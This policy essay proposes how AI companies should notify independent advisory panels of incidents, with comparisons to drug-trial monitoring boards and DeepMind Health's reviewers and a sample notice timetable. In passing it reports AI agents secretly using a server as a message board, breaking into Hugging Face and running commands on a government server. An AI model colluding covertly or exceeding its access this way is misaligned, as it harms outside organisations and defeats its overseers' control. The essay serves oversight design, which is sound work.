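Starting the disclosure deadline early will cause some false alarms. The deadline still can't start running until somebody notices a problem, so the company should also promise to search its old logs at fixed intervals and tell the panel how far back each search went.

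Staff who are trying to stop an incident can easily destroy the evidence, as OpenAI's responders did when they wiped the agents' message board. To prevent this, the company's systems should automatically stop deleting logs, agents' messages and agents' written reasoning at the first suspicion of an incident. The federal guidance also recommends keeping test environments and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Storage costs money, but the bigger drawbacks are the risk of keeping a dangerous model and the loss of privacy for users whose conversations are in the archive. The agreement should state who can open the archive and when the company may delete it.

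### Direct access and control of the scope

A panel needs to be able to test whether the records it receives are complete, as METR did at OpenAI. One or two technical specialists working for the panel, with read-only accounts, could search the records on the company's premises and draw random samples to see whether anything is missing. The company would have to vet the specialists and pay engineers to help them, and each extra account is another that a thief could use.

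Access to a finished model is a poor substitute for access inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests shortly before release could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system, and an outsider can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

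A panel with good access can still miss an important subject if the company chooses the questions. Axon's ethics board spent a year on a small police pilot, and the company never asked it about drones in schools. The panel should write the questions, and the company should have a few days to object in writing. If the company insists on leaving something out, the panel should record the reason and whether anyone else is examining it. The panel should also be able to follow events back to earlier dates without negotiating a new agreement, which METR would have needed to investigate what happened in May. A wider investigation takes longer, however. METR could barely absorb the results of some of its searches in six days, and a panel that asks about everything may not complete any of its inquiries.

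### Staff, money and conversations with employees

A panel of part-time members, such as OpenAI's safety committee, needs at least one full-time analyst and a budget for technical tests and legal advice. The expense would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a panel that relies on the company's money may become reluctant to criticise it. Meta reduced this risk for its Oversight Board by paying several years of funding into a separate trust in advance.

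Employees need written rules on what they can tell the panel. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues worried about having their personal phones searched for messages to outsiders. His remarks appear in a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

A workable rule would let any employee answer the panel's questions about an incident without asking a manager first, and would forbid the company from punishing honest answers. Managers would lose some control over what outsiders hear. Some of what employees say will be wrong, so the panel should check it against the records before relying on it.

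Confidentiality terms should list what members must keep secret, such as unfixed security flaws, personal data and unreleased designs. If everything the company tells them is secret, members can't even say that they disagree with the company. Each restriction should end when the reason for it does, for instance when engineers fix the flaw.

If confidential information leaks and the company wants to find the source, the managers whose work the panel reviews shouldn't run the inquiry, but an outside lawyer could. During the inquiry, the company could suspend the suspected member's access and keep sharing documents with the other members. If it suspects the wrong person, though, the actual source will continue to receive documents. Any rule against leaks should also exempt legally protected whistleblowing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends clear protection for whistleblowers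 and a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators.

### Publication and the company's reply

The public got only a broad summary of METR and Redwood Research's report on OpenAI's monitoring system. Apollo Research has better terms for its current work at OpenAI, according to extracts Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A panel could adopt the same rule and give the company a fixed period to request redactions. But the company's staff may be less candid with a panel that publishes.

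Publication doesn't oblige the company to respond. Nothing required OpenAI to explain itself when it told its well-being council that it would go ahead with adult mode. The agreement should require a written answer to every question and recommendation, with a reason for each refusal. It should also require the company to correct any answer that was literally true but misleading, as some of Facebook's answers about cross-check were. These requirements would take up managers' time, and managers might still be evasive, but the panel would have a dated statement to challenge.

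Regulators have stronger remedies than advisory panels when a company discloses too little. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. An advisory panel can't open such an investigation, so it needs the company to promise access in writing.

### The reporting model of Kolt and colleagues

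An agreement with one company won't help a panel see incidents at others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for sharing information about incidents across the industry. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report.

Developers would divide what they know into three categories. Details of how they build and deploy models, including upcoming training runs, would go only to government bodies. The other two categories, risks and harms (including near misses) and safeguards, would go to government, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join.

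The independent experts would receive roughly the same safety information as the participating developers and advise governments on what developers should report. They would need specialist knowledge that officials lack, a talent for spotting how systems can fail, and the ability to keep information secure. Kolt and colleagues list independence among the qualities that government recipients need but set no criteria for the experts' independence, which seems an oversight.

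Suppose OpenAI had belonged to such a system in May 2026, when some of its staff saw agents using a server as a message board. If it had reported this as a near miss, a cybersecurity expert at a university might have warned that the agents could cooperate on an attack. But incident reports in this system leave out the AI model's training methods, architecture and data, so only the government could have learned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations.

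The experts also couldn't search a company's logs, so they would depend on the accuracy of its reports. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that companies may misreport, deliberately or not, and suggest legal penalties and approved auditors if governments make the system compulsory. In a voluntary system, companies could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith. Companies could also remove their names from damaging reports before experts and competitors saw them. The paper doesn't specify how soon a report would be due.

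CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, and having an independent agency investigate significant incidents. Its review of other industries found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. The German wiki case is a good reason to include the public, because outside researchers exposed it.

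### Monitoring committees in drug trials

Large drug trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a small outside group of doctors, statisticians and other experts who examine the results while the trial is still running. The board can see which patients received the drug and which received a placebo. The company normally can't see this until the trial ends, so that its hopes for the drug don't affect how it runs the trial. The board may recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming people, or if it works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving others a placebo.

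In March 2021 one of these boards objected to a company's announcement within a day. On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of about 32,000 people. It based this figure on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February, but the board had seen more recent data. The board wrote to the company and US health officials that the announcement used outdated and potentially misleading figures. According to press accounts of the letter, the board had seen estimates between 69% and 74%.

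The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government agency that had appointed the board, made the concern public early on 23 March. Two days later AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis showing 76% efficacy, based on 190 cases. Efficacy was 74% in the peer-reviewed results later that year.

Rough arithmetic gives an estimate of the cases the first announcement left out. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the disease rate in the vaccine group to the rate in the placebo group. Since twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo, 79% implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group, because 1 − (42 ÷ 2) ÷ 99 is about 0.79. For 76% and 190 cases, the split is about 62 and 128. If the first 141 cases stayed the same, the 49 additional ones included about 20 in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of only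 about two-thirds for those cases. So few cases are weak evidence by themselves, but including them lowered the overall estimate from 79% to 76%.

The vaccine worked well by any of these figures, so the dispute was mainly about candour. The board could object quickly because it already had the data, and it reported to an agency that was free to publish. OpenAI's well-being council has no publicly known right to see comparable data or to report to an agency that is free to publish.

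Drug trials are easier to monitor than AI systems in that a trial's protocol sets out in advance what the researchers will count, while nobody can list everything an AI agent might do wrong. An AI company also has to read its own logs to run its systems safely, so it can't stay ignorant of the results as a drug company does. But it could let a panel see the raw records before it announces what they show.

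### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave one of its own panels considerable freedom. In 2016 its health division was developing Streams, an app that alerts hospital doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, which drew public criticism. That July, DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert. The reviewers had a budget to commission outside work and published annual reports.

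In their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear. They had also paid outside specialists to test the security of DeepMind Health's systems. Days before the report, the UK's data protection regulator had ruled that the Royal Free broke the law when it supplied the records, a legal finding the panel had no power to make. In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked DeepMind Health to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, and warned that it might gain too much power over hospitals that depended on its software.

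In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. The company closed the panel, saying that a body set up for a British division was unlikely to suit a global effort. The reviewers lost their role just as DeepMind's relationship with Google, which they had asked about, was changing. They had used their budget and their freedom to publish to produce useful criticism, but neither could stop the company from closing the panel. An agreement could at least give a panel a fixed term and the right to publish a final report if the company ends it early.

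### The promises of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic had begun giving outside evaluators better access by mid-October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR is getting access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR is also investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

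OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. Goodfire, another assessor, studies the inner workings of models and will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's work could still uncover incidents, because one of the claims it will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. To test this properly, Apollo will have to look at the models' past behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies withhold access or resources, or give the findings little weight in their decisions.

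On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of controls and audits. Companies monitor their models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. They also agree to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted by CNBC). The fourth layer is an independent committee that oversees the internal teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

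The companies have agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The committee will review compliance with the accord. It would be a natural recipient for incident reports, but the published milestones don't require a company to send it any.

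The federal government is also designing an incident-reporting process. Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (9 October 2026) reported that the administration had taken a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security duty. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement didn't specify any sanctions or a way to monitor compliance.

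Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that it was considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until about 1 February 2027, to submit its recommendations.

Illinois's SB 315 combines incident reporting with outside audits. From the start of 2027, it and New York's RAISE Act will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most such incidents in California. However, Fischer and Presta point out that both laws use essentially California's definition of a critical safety incident, and no AI break-out so far has clearly met it. Audits are periodic, so one might reveal a missing report months later, but it won't alert a panel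 during an incident.

As of early December 2026, none of these arrangements has a published rule requiring anyone to tell an advisory panel about an incident. Panels could learn a good deal from what the evaluators publish, but that will depend on when it comes out and what the companies redact.

### Objections

Besides the risk that a frank report will become evidence in court, the legal objection includes the effect of disclosure rules on what companies test and report. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose test results might discourage companies from testing thoroughly. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia, who fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls,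 which need both incentives to disclose and credible consequences for companies that fail to act.

A legal safe harbour could protect companies for reporting an incident without excusing the harm it caused. In November, Bloomberg reported that task force officials had urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to encourage companies to report them. If such limits are too broad, a company could escape responsibility by reporting. The concern about evidence is weaker for logs than for written opinions, because the logs exist whether or not a panel reads them.

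The security objection is easier to answer, because a panel doesn't need the technical details of an unfixed flaw on the first day. OpenAI could have told a panel that an agent had run commands on a government server, but left out which server it was and how the agent did it. Members could read the details on the company's premises once engineers had fixed the flaw.

Trade secrets need similar precautions, along with rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before a panel member can work for a competitor. Anthropic considers some details of its computing power and training too sensitive to publish, but it wants outside evaluators to examine its confidential information and publish their conclusions. Drug monitoring boards also see commercially valuable data before anyone else does. These precautions can't stop a member from remembering a useful idea, so a company may reasonably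 withhold some designs if it tells the panel it has done so.

An early notice only has to cover what people suspect and what they don't know. The panel can wait before giving advice, because early information is often wrong, as the first accounts of the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face were, and acting on it may lead the panel to recommend the wrong fix. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US Congress, companies would similarly report within seven days of discovering dangerous activity and add information later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

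It is harder to prevent capture, the risk that a panel becomes too close to the company that pays it and gives it access. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

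Government funding has problems too. The federal guidance invites companies to send incident reports to the Commerce Department's AI safety centre. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

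A pooled fund that several companies and foundations pay into would make a panel less dependent on any one of them. Fixed terms for members and public declarations of interest would help too. A company's own panel would still need the company's cooperation, so it can't replace a regulator with the power to demand records.

### A sample notice procedure

This example procedure is for an invented company with an expert council, and no company has adopted it. Day 0 is the day an employee, contractor or outsider first reports a suspicion to the company. All deadlines are in calendar days.

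| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Incident lead | Opens a dated record and stops the deletion of logs, agents' messages and copies of the affected systems |
| Day 1 | Head of security | Pauses the affected test or product if it may still be causing harm, and warns any outside organisation involved |
| Day 2 | Council liaison | Phones the council's chair and sends half a page on what the system did, who may be affected and what nobody knows yet |
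| Day 5 | Council's analyst | Receives read-only access and checks a random sample of records for gaps |
| Day 7 | Council chair | Sends the council's questions and the proposed scope |
| Day 10 | General counsel | Lists everything the company is withholding, with a reason for each item |
| Day 14 | Incident lead | Sends a chronology that includes earlier related events and staff decisions, then updates it every two weeks |
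| Day 30 | Council chair | Sends the council's advice, marked as provisional if important facts are missing |
| Day 45 | Chief executive | Answers each recommendation in writing |
| Day 60 | Council chair | Gives the company a draft public report and ten days to request redactions |
| Day 75 | Council chair | Publishes the report and states whether the company removed anything important |

Before the company restarts a paused test or product, the chief executive must give the council's chair two days' notice and record the reasons for overriding any objection. The chair of the board's safety committee settles disputes about withheld records within five days. Near misses that pose no continuing danger go on a monthly list, with one line about each and a note of any similar cases.

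Under these rules, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have led to a phone call by 29 June, 12 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the incident lead had decided the alert was harmless, the council liaison would still have had to tell the chair why.
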